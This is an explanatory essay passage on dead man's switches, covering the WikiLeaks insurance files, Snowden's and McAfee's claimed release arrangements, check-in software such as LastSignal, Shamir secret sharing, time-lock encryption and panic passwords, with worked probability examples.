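Thirty years after the Cold War, a Russian politician used the system as an open threat. In the summer of 2025, President Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war against Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, criticised the ultimatum. After Trump called him a failed president and told him to watch his words, Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand, which he had no authority to activate. Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) reports that Trump then announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines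 to "appropriate regions" in case the statements were more than talk. This military response resembles the British survey respondents' preference for more military spending, but Trump objected to Medvedev's statements generally and may have been responding to the insults as much as to the Dead Hand. Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman then stressed that Putin determines Russia's foreign policy.

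## The WikiLeaks insurance files and Snowden's release arrangement

The Soviet Union kept its elaborate switch secret. WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents that Julian Assange founded in 2006, took roughly the opposite approach. On 30 July 2010 it put a file called "insurance.aes256" on its website for anyone to download, and it never explained what would open it.

A few days earlier, WikiLeaks had released about 77,000 secret American military documents on the war in Afghanistan. The new file was 1.4 gigabytes, 20 times the size of that release. The cryptographer Paul Kocher told the Associated Press (2010) that nobody had any chance of working out what was in it. According to Australian Book Review, WikiLeaks also mailed copies on dozens of USB sticks to supporters around the world. Bloggers guessed that the file was a threat to publish more if the authorities moved against the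 organisation. WikiLeaks told the Associated Press only that it did not discuss security procedures.

In early December 2010, just after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, Assange answered a question in an online chat about what would happen if someone "took him out". He said that more than 100,000 people had encrypted copies of leaked material and that "if something happens to us, the key parts will be released automatically" (Truthdig, *Julian Assange Has a Backup Plan*). Rediff (2010) reported the remark alongside his complaint about death threats.

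That statement is vague. "Key parts" could mean pieces of the key or the most important documents. "Automatically" could mean by a program or by a friend with instructions. "Something" could be a murder, an arrest or a raid on the servers. Leaving an opponent unsure is one of Ellsberg's ways to make a threat plausible, but it also lets the threatener do nothing without visibly breaking his word. British police arrested Assange on 7 December, within days of the chat, and again in April 2019, after which he spent five years in a London prison. The key to the 2010 file is still not publicly known. Arrest may never have been a trigger, the threat may have been empty, or somebody may have decided not to carry it out.

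One strength of the design was that nobody could recall 100,000 copies of a file, so a coercer who wanted to stop the release had to stop the key, which was short enough to fit in a text message. The drawback was that outsiders couldn't tell whether the file contained secrets or random data. Schneier (2010), in *WikiLeaks Insurance File*, suggested a way to prove that the documents were genuine, which WikiLeaks didn't use. The publisher would encrypt each document under its own key, let an outsider pick one at random, and publish only that document's key. If half the documents were junk, ten random picks would all be genuine only about once in a thousand tries.

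WikiLeaks kept posting insurance files, including one in February 2012, three in August 2013 and others in December 2016 and February 2017. Heavy, a news site, points out that some were only encrypted copies of a coming publication, which WikiLeaks spread in advance so that nobody could block it. Those files were meant to guarantee publication and had little to do with protecting anyone's life, but they look the same to outsiders as files meant for protection.

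Vice complained that the file seemed to protect only Assange. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who had leaked the cables, was in solitary confinement for 23 hours a day, and no one released a key on her behalf.

### How the passphrase got out

The full cables came out in 2011, though nobody had coerced anyone and no switch had triggered the release. Schneier reconstructed the sequence of events in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, and the book at the centre of the affair describes one of them.

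1. WikiLeaks wanted to share the cables with The Guardian, the British newspaper. It encrypted a file that still contained the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, and put it at a hidden address on its server.
2. Assange wrote a long passphrase on a scrap of paper for the Guardian journalist David Leigh. He told Leigh to add one more word when typing it, which he had left off the paper.
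3. The Guardian downloaded and decrypted the file, and WikiLeaks took it off the server.
4. A copy of the encrypted file turned up on BitTorrent, a system through which users pass files to one another. Schneier did not know how. Somebody may have found the hidden address while the file was still there.
5. On 1 February 2011 Guardian Books published *WikiLeaks*, by Leigh and Luke Harding. It describes the scene with the scrap of paper and prints the whole passphrase, including the extra word.
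6. Some seven months later a reader tried the passphrase on the BitTorrent file, and it worked. Copies of the decrypted cables spread, and at the start of September WikiLeaks published the full set itself.

The Guardian said in its defence that WikiLeaks had called the password temporary and had then had seven months to protect the files. The misunderstanding is easy to make because a website can cancel a password, which it checks at every login. An encrypted file has no such check, so the passphrase that opened it in 2010 will always open any copy already on someone else's disk. Assange had left a word out of the written passphrase, which protected the cables from a thief who found the paper, but not from a custodian who remembered the word and thought the passphrase had expired.

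Schneier wasn't sure whether this was the insurance file, and scolded WikiLeaks for using the same key for both, "if that's what you did". They were probably separate files, because WikiLeaks had advertised the insurance file and left it up, but had hidden the Guardian's file and then removed it. The timing also counts against a shared key. If the printed passphrase had opened the insurance file, any of the 100,000 people with a copy could have opened it on the day the book came out, yet the cables stayed secret for months. This is good evidence but not proof, since possibly nobody thought to try.

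Either way, the same thing could happen with any disclosure switch. If the AI researcher who left an encrypted file with three newspapers has second thoughts and writes a milder version under a new key, the newspapers will still have the old file, and her custodian may still have the old key.

### What Snowden and Greenwald said

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large set of the agency's documents in 2013 and went public as their source on 9 June. On 17 June he told readers of The Guardian that the American government could not cover the matter up "by jailing or murdering me". The following week, Glenn Greenwald, the Guardian journalist who had broken the story, described a safeguard to Lake for the Daily Beast article *Greenwald*. He said that many people around the world had encrypted copies of the archive but no passwords, and that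 Snowden had arranged for them to get access "if anything happens at all" to him. At the time, Greenwald said the aim was to make sure that the stories would be published.

In July Greenwald gave a different account, in remarks that appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden revelations*. He called the arrangement "more nuanced" than a release on Snowden's death and said it was meant to remove any incentive for American violence "designed to end his life". After an Argentine newspaper quoted him on how much damage the documents could do, critics accused him and Snowden of blackmail. He replied in a column that Common Dreams (2013) carried, writing that he was only reporting the precautions Snowden said he had taken, and that he had no access to the "insurance" documents and no part in the switch. He added that the government should be praying for Snowden's safety. He denied that this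 was a threat, but a government considering an attack would have had to treat it as one.

Snowden described the trigger as jail or murder. Greenwald first said it was anything at all happening to Snowden, then that it was a violent death, with unspecified nuances. The difference matters because the United States could seize Snowden and keep him alive without setting off the release if only death triggered it, but not if arrest did.

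How the release would have worked is still unknown. Schneier assumed "some sort of automatic system", and readers of his blog guessed that it used threshold sharing, in which several custodians must combine their parts of a key. StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, considered a simpler possibility, a lawyer with instructions. The writer observed that an opponent can inspect an open-source program but can't check a lawyer's instructions without knowing who the lawyer is. The NSA also can't safely assume a bluff.

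The most detailed description of Snowden's arrangement came in November 2013, when Reuters quoted "seven current and former" officials and other sources, all anonymous, who believed that he kept a "doomsday" cache on a data cloud (Dawn, *Spies worry over 'doomsday' cache stashed by Edward Snowden*, 2013). Two of the sources said that opening the cache took several passwords, which at least three people had and which worked only during a short window each day. This can't be the encrypted copies Greenwald had described, because only a server that checks the time can enforce a daily window. An agency can raid or block such a server. The officials also had reasons to make Snowden sound dangerous. *Is 'Doomsday Cache' Story Latest Effort to Smear Snowden?* (Common Dreams, 2013) quotes the journalist Kevin Gosztola calling the story "spoon-fed" propaganda. Greenwald told Reuters that he stood by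 what he had said about precautions and had nothing to add.

Snowden complicated the account that October. He told The New York Times that he had given all his files to journalists and taken none to Russia, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says 'zero percent chance' that Russia, China have gotten NSA docs*. Other people could still have had copies, but nothing he said there confirms it. The public evidence for the switch is mostly Greenwald's report of what Snowden told him.

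The one first-hand account of a plan for Snowden's arrest concerns a website. Lee (2014), a security technologist who had helped Snowden to contact journalists, built him a site with a manifesto and a petition against surveillance. Snowden expected to be arrested quickly and prevented from speaking, and the site was meant to present his case if that happened. When Snowden's name became public, Lee realised that he had no instructions on whether to launch the site himself if Snowden disappeared, so he emailed to ask. On 13 June, four days after going public, Snowden replied from hiding in Hong Kong and told him to hold off. The site never went live because Snowden remained free to speak for himself.

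If Lee had been running a strict switch with a two-day grace period, it might well have fired during that silence, even though Snowden was safe and only hard to reach. Lee had doubts, so he waited. His account doesn't show that the arrangement for the document archive was equally loose, but it does show that Snowden, who planned carefully, could leave a basic question like this open until someone asked.

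A mass release was an odd threat given Snowden's own principles. Greenwald told Lake that Snowden was "vehement" about journalists choosing what to publish, and did not want to expose undercover staff or technical blueprints of the NSA's systems. Opening the full archive to many people could have exposed both. Someone with these principles has the usual reason to automate the threat, but also a good reason not to set it up at all.

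### Would someone kill to open the archive?

In *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, Schneier (2013) wrote that in Snowden's place he would worry more about someone killing him to get the documents released than about someone killing him to keep them secret. The first commenter on the post replied that the switch also gives the American government a motive to protect Snowden from everyone else. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013) states the objection in its headline and the reply in the line beneath it.

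The objection applies only if the killer wants the documents public. A rival intelligence service would usually prefer to read them alone, and Russia, where Snowden was living, had easier ways to learn what he knew than killing him. One of Schneier's readers added that the killer would need a fair idea of what was in the files, because their release might hurt the killer too. That leaves people who want mass disclosure for its own sake or to hurt the United States. They would have had to find Snowden in Russia and trust that his death would open the archive. The danger to Snowden seems to have been small, but it could be much larger for a holder who lives at a known address.

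Greenwald's vagueness may have helped protect Snowden. In an invented example, two attackers each lose 20 by attacking. The first wants the files out and gains 50 if the switch fires, so he attacks only if he thinks the chance of that is above 40 percent. The second wants Snowden dead, gains 60 from killing him, and loses 150 if the files come out, so he attacks only if he thinks the chance is below about 27 percent. A switch that both believe is 30 or 35 percent likely to fire deters both. No holder can tune other people's beliefs that finely, but a switch that everyone regards as certain to fire is not always the safest.

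The reply to Schneier is right that the American government had a motive to protect Snowden, but its agents could hardly guard a fugitive in Moscow. The government's actions also fit the reply badly. It revoked Snowden's passport and pressed its allies to close their airspace to a plane that might be carrying him, which, by Greenwald's account, is how he came to be stuck in Russia. Greenwald called this incredibly foolish given the documents Snowden had. He may have been right, but it also suggests that officials either doubted the switch or cared more about catching Snowden than about preventing a release. Several of Schneier's readers took the second view. They thought Washington mainly wanted to make an example of a leaker, which a release of documents would not have prevented.

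The reply has a worse problem. If the holder's death triggers a switch, anyone with power over the holder can trigger it. Russia could in principle have used Snowden's safety to put pressure on the United States, though there is no sign that it did. An AI controller whose switch would damage her own company or country would give the same leverage to anyone who captured her.

The deterrent also weakens over time. Another of Schneier's readers wrote that the chance of the United States breaking into the switch would grow as the value of the information shrank. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage from a release halves every year, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance that an agency quietly gets hold of the key or the custodians. After five years, about 3 percent of the damage is left and the switch has a 59 percent chance of still being intact, so the expected penalty is below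 2 percent of what it was at the start.

In practice, the deterrent probably lost value more slowly at first. Reuters reported that Snowden had taken between 50,000 and 200,000 documents, and the website Cryptome counted a little over 500 published by November 2013, so newspapers had published at most 1 percent of them. The unpublished documents also lose value, because agencies can change their systems and move exposed staff without telling anyone. As for break-ins, Greenwald told Lake that he had mentioned to his partner over Skype that he would send an encrypted copy, and two days later someone stole the partner's laptop, and nothing else, from their house in Rio. Greenwald did not claim that the two events were connected. Years later Richard Ledgett, who had run the NSA's task force on the leaks, advised Barton Gellman, another journalist with Snowden documents, to assume that someone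 had breached his defences. Schneier repeats the exchange in *Bart Gellman on Snowden*.

An attacker's motive can also weaken over time. Once Snowden had told his story, silencing him would have achieved little, so a weaker threat may have been enough to deter an attack. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wanted to punish him.

### McAfee's 31 terabytes

John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee, made a much more specific threat. In June 2019, when he was wanted in the United States over his taxes, he wrote on Twitter that if he was arrested or disappeared, more than 31 terabytes of incriminating data about corrupt officials would go to the press. The Daily Dot compared this with the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million files on offshore finance that totaled 2.6 terabytes, about a twelfth of what McAfee claimed to have.

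Spanish police arrested John McAfee in October 2020. By his own terms, his arrest should have triggered the data's release, but the data didn't come out. On 23 June 2021, hours after a Spanish court approved his extradition, guards found him dead in his cell near Barcelona, apparently by suicide. Czopek (2021), in *Rumors surrounding John McAfee's death linked to QAnon conspiracy*, notes that he had earlier tweeted that he had no intention of killing himself, which fed the suspicion that he was murdered.

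After McAfee's death, rumors spread about the files he had described. A picture of the letter Q appeared on his Instagram account, and some people took it for a key to files on the Ethereum blockchain, though *Did John McAfee Put A Dead Man’s Switch On Ethereum? (2021)* found no clear sign that he had planned this. A fake website headed "CONTINGENCY PLAN ACTIVATED" counted down from 28 days. When a block of flats near Miami Beach collapsed the day after his death, social media users claimed that his files had been inside, a claim Snopes examined in *Did John McAfee Hide Files at Collapsed Miami Building?* No archive of the kind he described is publicly known to have appeared.

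Snowden had set off a similar rumour in August 2016 by tweeting a string of 64 characters, the length of a 256-bit key in hexadecimal. People concluded that he was dead and that his switch had fired. He deleted the tweet, and International Business Times' *Edward Snowden back on Twitter, squashes death conspiracy theory with Mark Twain* reports that he quoted Twain on exaggerated reports of one's death. If the public can't tell whether a switch has fired, a coercer can't easily tell either, and a hoaxer can exploit the uncertainty.

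### Reading an attack that never came

No one is known to have tried to kill Snowden, but whether the switch deserves credit depends almost entirely on how much danger he would have been in without it. If the chance of an attempt on his life was 2 percent without the switch and 1 percent with it, then the chance of no attempt was 98 percent without it and 99 percent with it, so the absence of an attempt is very weak evidence that the switch worked. If the switch had instead cut the danger from 50 percent to 5, the absence of an attempt would be much stronger evidence, because it would be almost twice as likely with the switch as without. Greenwald wrote in July 2013 that Snowden did not believe the American government was trying to kill him, so by Snowden's own estimate his situation was closer to the first case.

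The cases in which something did happen are more informative. Police arrested Assange twice, and McAfee once before he died, but the promised material did not follow in either case. McAfee's failure is clearer because he had named arrest as a trigger. A coercer who has heard of McAfee will guess that the next announced archive is a bluff, so a holder whose switch is real has to offer evidence, such as Schneier's test with randomly chosen documents.

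Famous cases are also a skewed sample, because people who announce a switch may be the ones most inclined to bluff, and a private switch that worked would not make the news. One reader of Schneier's blog wrote that he had used such a scheme against capable opponents and had learned it by studying KGB methods. He sent a trusted partner a coded message at regular intervals, and if one didn't arrive, the partner was to open a package and act on it. He recommended keeping such arrangements short and the partner out of the opponents' reach. He gave no names or dates, so there is no way to check whether the scheme protected him.

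## Software that releases secrets after missed check-ins

Software can now take the place of a partner who opens a package when a coded message fails to arrive. A current example is LastSignal, a free program by Claudio Benvenuti that people run on their own servers. Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, wrote about it in February 2026. LastSignal's home page suggests using it for farewell letters, for recovering a Bitcoin wallet, and as a "Whistleblower Safeguard", which is roughly what the researcher at the AI company wants.

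### One release, step by step

Suppose she leaves her file to a newspaper editor through LastSignal. The program works in this order.

1. The editor accepts an emailed invitation and chooses a passphrase. His browser turns the passphrase into a pair of keys, sends the public one to the server and discards the private one. The same passphrase will produce it again later.
2. The researcher writes her message. Her browser encrypts it under a fresh random key and then encrypts that key with the editor's public key. A second recipient would need only another encrypted copy of the small key.
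3. The server stores the encrypted message and key, the email addresses and a log of check-ins.
4. At regular intervals, monthly by default, the server emails the researcher, and she confirms that she is all right.
5. If she doesn't answer, the server sends reminders. A grace period follows, and then a "cooldown" in which she can still cancel the delivery with one click.
6. After the final reminder, a trusted contact whom she chose beforehand can confirm that she is alive but out of reach. Each confirmation postpones the delivery by a period she has set. The contact can't read the message.
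7. If nobody stops it, the server emails the editor, who types his passphrase and reads the message in his browser. The researcher can also add a delay of up to a year, during which he can't open it.

The server never holds a readable copy of the editor's files, so a burglar who stole it would get encrypted files, addresses and a record of her check-ins. He could still try to guess her passphrase. LastSignal's *Security Model* estimates that 1,000 graphics processors would need about three years to guess a passphrase of eight random lowercase letters, and about three trillion years to guess one of six random words.

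LastSignal's encryption doesn't help much against someone who is coercing the sender. Check-ins arrive by email, and so do login links, since the program has no passwords for senders. Anyone who controls the sender's mailbox can therefore cancel the delivery, and an unlocked phone may be all they need. They could also demand the sender's recovery code, which pauses delivery without email access, or force the sender to call the trusted contact and explain the silence with a false story, such as a walking holiday. These features are meant to prevent false triggers, but each can also be used to stop a disclosure.

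Someone who wants the file published can also use access to the user's mailbox to log in as her and trigger the delivery. This is less dangerous for her than the risk in Snowden's case, where Schneier worried that someone would kill Snowden to get his files released.

An optional delay of a week may help her, because the editor would learn that she had gone silent and could call her employer or the police while the file stayed shut. Since the switch fires in stages, her captor would still have something to lose by harming her.

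### When the service disappears first

*A brief history of death switches* (Eagleman, 2006), a short story in Nature, describes a world in which automatic messages from the dead preserve a whole society's memories. In the same year, Eagleman, a neuroscientist, started a real service called Deathswitch. It emailed users for their password on a schedule and prompted them several more times if they didn't reply. If they still didn't answer, it sent out their messages because, in the service's words as quoted by Priceonomics, "the computer deduces you are dead or critically disabled". A user who typed the password under threat would have passed the check, so the service would not have sent the messages.

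Deathswitch announced its closure in October 2015. Anyone who had relied on it for protection lost that protection without a coercer having to do anything. Closures are common in this business. The Digital Beyond's *RIP Digital Legacy Startups* reports that 26 of the 61 companies on the site's list of digital estate and online memorial services had a dead website or a domain name up for sale. Competitors had bought three of the 26, and the site attributed the other closures to few people seeing any value in paying for such a service.

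Running the program at home avoids that risk and adds others. LastSignal's makers don't operate or monitor anything for users, who must set up a mail server before the program can send email, according to Linuxiac's *LastSignal Is a New Open-Source Dead Man’s Switch You Can Self-Host*. Hackaday's writer worried that a routine software update might break the switch without anyone noticing, and suggested a small box with a countdown and a button instead. One of the site's readers thought a government could easily silence either a hosted service, with a court order, or a server on the holder's own property, and might cancel the holder's bank cards and internet connection on the same day.

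Most release software discloses nothing when it breaks, whereas a well-built train brake system also stops the train when a pipe bursts. To get similar protection from release software, someone outside has to treat the server's silence as an alarm and have the means to act on it, which is a reason to give the key to people.

### Splitting the key among custodians

A custodian who holds the whole key can leak it, lose it or refuse to hand it over. Afterwords (2026), another self-hosted program, combines the check-ins and grace period with a key that the holder's browser splits among trustees. This kind of splitting goes back to Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would need 252 keys.

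Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. The secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets one point on the parabola. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so any three custodians can find the secret by combining their points.

Suppose the researcher wants a 3-of-5 scheme and her secret is the number 11. She picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and forms

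q(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x².

Custodian 1 gets the remainder after dividing q(1) by 17, custodian 2 gets the remainder for q(2), and so on. Since q(1) is 19, the first share is 2. The five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

If the first three custodians pool their shares, they calculate 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from fitting a parabola through the points at 1, 2 and 3 and finding its value at 0, and they are the same for any secret. Custodians 1, 3 and 4 use the multipliers 2, −2 and 1 to get 4 − 28 + 1 = −23, and adding 17 twice gives 11 again.

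Suppose a coercer has the first two shares. From the first calculation, he knows that the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too, and he has learned nothing about it. For a real 256-bit key, the researcher would replace 17 with a prime number of at least 78 digits.

A coercer can defeat a k-of-n scheme by obtaining k shares to open the file early, or by stopping n − k + 1 custodians, which leaves too few to open it at all. Suppose each custodian independently has a 10 percent chance of giving in, whether the coercer wants the file opened or kept shut.

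| Scheme | Custodians needed for early release | Chance | Custodians needed for suppression | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Compared with a single custodian, a 3-of-5 scheme makes both an early leak and a failure to release less than a tenth as likely. The other rows make one failure rarer but the other more common. Someone whose file names her blackmailer might choose 2-of-5, because an early leak would harm her less than a failure to release. A file that would endanger the public if published calls for 4-of-5, though it may not belong in a disclosure switch at all.

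The figures assume that custodians fail separately, but people tend to pick custodians who have a lot in common. Suppose all five are the researcher's colleagues, and there is a 2 percent chance that a single event, such as a court order to their employer, reaches all of them. The chance of each kind of failure then rises from 0.9 to about 2.8 percent, most of it from the order. Adding ten more colleagues would make separate failures negligible but would not reduce the 2 percent. If the order could reach only two of the five, whoever was behind it would still need one of the other three, and the total would be about 1.4 percent. If the custodians live in the same city, one gang could also reach all of them in an evening.

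Strangers abroad, however, care less about the holder and may be open to bribes. Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, studied a scheme in which paid "registrars" hold shares of a key for decades, until the owner of some cryptocurrency dies. He points out that they can pool their shares at any time without leaving a trace, and that a briber can arrange this without having to trust them. In his revised scheme, the registrars' secret is useless without a second one, which can be read only from a glass disc with a random microscopic surface. A workshop presses three to five copies of the disc from a master, then destroys the master. A disc can't be emailed, but a thief with the right equipment could scan one in a matter of hours. Prost describes his figures as untested design estimates.

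His scheme also includes a yearly test. Each custodian publishes a value that only someone with a readable disc could produce, and anybody can check it against a record made at the start. If a custodian has lost his disc, the owner finds out in time to replace him. A disclosure switch could use the same test without glass discs, with each custodian proving every year that he still has his share.

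Shamir suggested issuing new shares from time to time. The researcher keeps the secret 11 but replaces 3 and 5 with other random numbers, which changes every share. Someone who steals two shares this year and a third after the change can't combine them to recover the secret. The custodians have to destroy the old shares, because any three of those would still reveal the secret. The passphrase in the Guardian's book similarly still opened the cables after the newspaper thought it had expired.

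### Encryption that opens by itself

*Time-lock encryption*, an online survey, starts from the WikiLeaks insurance file and considers whether anyone could build something similar without trusting a custodian. Encryption can make a file hard to open before a certain date, but it can't detect an assassination.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to lock a key behind a calculation that has to run one step at a time. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats this on each result, t times in all. The last result unlocks the key. A thousand computers are no faster than one, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut, because she made n by multiplying two secret primes.

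With primes 7 and 11, for example, n is 77. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter knows that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, which is 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. This shortcut saves little time for ten squarings but years for trillions.

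The waiting time for a time-lock puzzle is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of roughly 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor core for about three and a half years, and a second team needed two months with specialised hardware. The wait also starts only when someone begins computing, so a ten-year puzzle that nobody works on for five years opens after fifteen.

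The other method uses custodians who never see the file. Rivest and his colleagues proposed agents who would each publish a new secret every hour, so that people could encrypt messages to a future hour. In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler built a similar system on the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that ran 23 computers between them when the paper appeared. The computers share a signing key. In each round, which lasts 30 seconds in the paper, enough of them together sign the round's number, and that signature decrypts everything encrypted to that round. The network has no record of which files are waiting. According to slides from the cryptographers' association IACR, signing takes more than half of the members, so a coercer who wanted a file early would have to corrupt that many.

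With either method, a release date alone doesn't make a check-in switch. Gailly and his colleagues write that once the time has come, "even the encryptor cannot prevent decryption." If the researcher encrypts her file to 1 March and gives it to the newspapers, they will read it on 1 March whether or not anyone has harmed her. So the file doesn't deter a coercer from kidnapping her in February, because leaving her alone wouldn't stop its release.

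The release date can depend on her safety only if she can keep postponing it. *Time-lock encryption* describes how this could work with bitcoins. The owner gives a friend a time-locked copy of his key, and before it opens he moves the coins to a new address, which makes the copy worthless. If he dies, the friend eventually gets the coins. A secret can't be made worthless this way, so the researcher would have to leave the file with a custodian, encrypted to a date two weeks away, and replace it every week with a version encrypted to a later date. The custodian would also have to delete each old version, because any copy he kept would still open on its original date.

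Sarcophagus, a service that runs on cryptocurrency networks, pays people it calls *archeologists* to help release a user's secret after a missed check-in. An archeologist provides an outer layer of encryption, and the user checks in by renewing it before each deadline. If the user misses a deadline, the archeologist removes the layer, and the intended recipient can open the rest (*On the Heritage of Crypto Assets*, 2022).

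Sealed files that people hand out years in advance also carry a risk, because a copy on a newspaper's disk keeps its original encryption even if someone later finds a way to break it, whereas a running service can change its encryption. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected methods, but they said that the American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were sound. LastSignal and tlock both rely on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break and which those standards are meant to replace.

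### How long a captor has

If a researcher must enter a code every Sunday, with two days' grace, a captor who seizes the researcher at a random moment has between two and nine days before the software releases the secrets. If he needs three days to get what he wants, the software releases the secrets before he finishes only if the Sunday deadline falls within the first day, a chance of 1/7. If he needs five, the deadline has to fall within the first three days, a chance of 3/7.

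If check-ins are T days apart, the grace period is g days and a coercion lasts L days, the chance of release during the coercion is (L − g)/T, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The coercer who stayed away if q was at least 0.36 would be deterred by the 0.43 chance for a five-day coercion, but not by the 0.14 chance for a three-day one.

A captor who has watched her for a few weeks will time the kidnapping around her check-ins. If he seizes her just after she sends Sunday's code, the switch will go off before he finishes only if he needs more than nine days.

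He can also force her to check in. If he has an even chance of getting a valid code out of her on Sunday, the two figures fall to 1/14 and 3/14, and neither would deter him. If he can always get one, the switch never fires and he can take as long as he likes. Some switches run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Prost notes that a coercer who wants such a switch to fire can pay the operators of those computers to ignore the owner's proof of life until the deadline has passed.

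LastSignal's monthly default is better suited to delivering farewell letters than to deterring kidnappers. Even with only two days' grace, a switch with monthly check-ins would fire during a five-day coercion one time in ten. With daily check-ins and the same grace, it would fire two to three days after a seizure, so a captor who needed three days would always run out of time. But daily check-ins also create more chances for an innocent mishap to trigger a release.

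### Bad weeks

With a 1 percent chance of an innocent miss at each check-in, the researcher's yearly risk of a false trigger was 41 percent for weekly check-ins and 97 percent for daily ones, so a daily switch that fired on a single miss would be useless. Requiring two daily misses in a row lowers the yearly risk to about 3.5 percent, and requiring three lowers it to about one in 2,800. Each additional required miss delays the switch by only one day.

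The apparent benefit depends on the misses being independent, and they aren't, because whatever stops her from checking in on Monday is often still there on Tuesday. She may be in hospital, or she may have lost her phone. LastSignal's makers list coma, travel, spam filters and lost devices among the things their system can't tell apart from death. If a spam filter catches the first prompt, it will probably catch the reminders too, so five reminders may protect her no better than one.

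If she still misses 1 percent of days overall, but has an even chance of missing the day after any missed day, she misses between three and four days in an average year, as before, but they come in clusters.

| Daily misses in a row needed to fire | Time from seizure to firing | Yearly chance of a false trigger, independent misses | Yearly chance, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1 day | 97% | 84% |
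| 2 | 1 to 2 days | 3.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 to 3 days | 0.04% | 37% |
| 7 | 6 to 7 days | practically zero | 2.8% |

If misses cluster, she has to wait for seven in a row to get a false-trigger rate as low as two in a row seemed to offer, which gives a captor about a week. The even chance is a guess, and I expect the true number to vary a lot from person to person, but any serious clustering means she needs a longer run of misses. Outages are an even worse problem for a service with many users. If its mail provider fails for three days, everybody's check-ins stop at once, and its warnings to trusted contacts might stop too.

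Prost makes the same complaint about cryptocurrency inheritance. A short waiting period can open the estate of somebody who is travelling or in hospital, while a long one delays every real inheritance. He therefore requires one of the people who hold a copy of the disc to confirm the death by reading it after the waiting period. Without a confirmation, the process stops automatically. Under this rule, the newspapers would get the researcher's key only if somebody who knows her had looked for her and failed to find her. A coercer could then suppress the release by frightening that person, so it would be wise to choose several people and let any one of them confirm.

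People who check on someone can also do things that a program can't. One Hackaday reader described a friend living alone in the desert who had built a box that sent an alert if he didn't reset it every 48 hours. When the alert came, the man who received it called the reader, who flew out and found his friend on a mountainside with a leg broken in several places. This is only an anecdote, and a kidnapper, unlike the injured man, would not want rescuers to come. But the alert went to someone who knew whom to call, and a false alarm would have led to a wasted flight. If a missed check-in first sends someone to the researcher's flat, and the secrets go to newspapers only later, she can miss several check-ins a year without serious consequences.

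### Checking in under threat

None of these adjustments helps if the captor forces her to check in on time, so she also needs a duress signal. In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner examined the best-known kind, in which a person has one ordinary password and another that seems to work normally but reports a threat. They found that it protects people only in a narrow range of cases.

A panic code works fairly well for a burglar alarm. An employee whom a burglar forces into her office has one code that turns the alarm off and another that appears to do the same but calls the police. Making her enter both doesn't help the burglar, because the panic code calls the police the first time she enters it. He can, however, make her write both down and pick one himself, which gives him an even chance of picking the real one. With four panic codes and one real code, his chance would fall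 to one in five.

A cash machine is harder to protect. If a panic PIN makes the machine hand out marked notes, a robber who knows this can make his victim withdraw money twice with different PINs, and one of the withdrawals has to give him unmarked notes. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone enters two different valid PINs within a certain time. The order must not matter, because otherwise the robber could learn from the lock which PIN is real. He can still learn this if he knows that the victim used her real PIN an hour earlier. The lock also does little against an employer or a violent partner, who can wait for it to end.

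For these persistent coercers, they proposed passwords made of five dictionary words. One set of five is the real password, any other five dictionary words raise the alarm, and anything else is an error. The victim can invent new panic passwords for as long as the coercer keeps asking, and most typing mistakes should produce an error instead of an alarm. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10^22 possible passwords.

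Whether a check-in resembles the burglar alarm or the cash machine depends on how the custodian treats a panic code. If he ignores it and waits for a proper one, the captor can make the researcher send every code she knows, and one of them will be accepted. If a single panic code raises an alarm that no later code can cancel, she is in the position of the employee. The alarm also goes out at the deadline, with no grace period. A three-day captivity has a 3/7 chance of including a Sunday, and if the captor picks one of her two codes at random, the chance that the custodian gets a warning is 3/14. Without a panic code, a captor who could force the check-in would face no such risk.

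The warning has to trigger a response the captor can't see. If it published her file, he would read about it and know what she had typed. It could instead bring the police, or lead her company to quietly withdraw her access.

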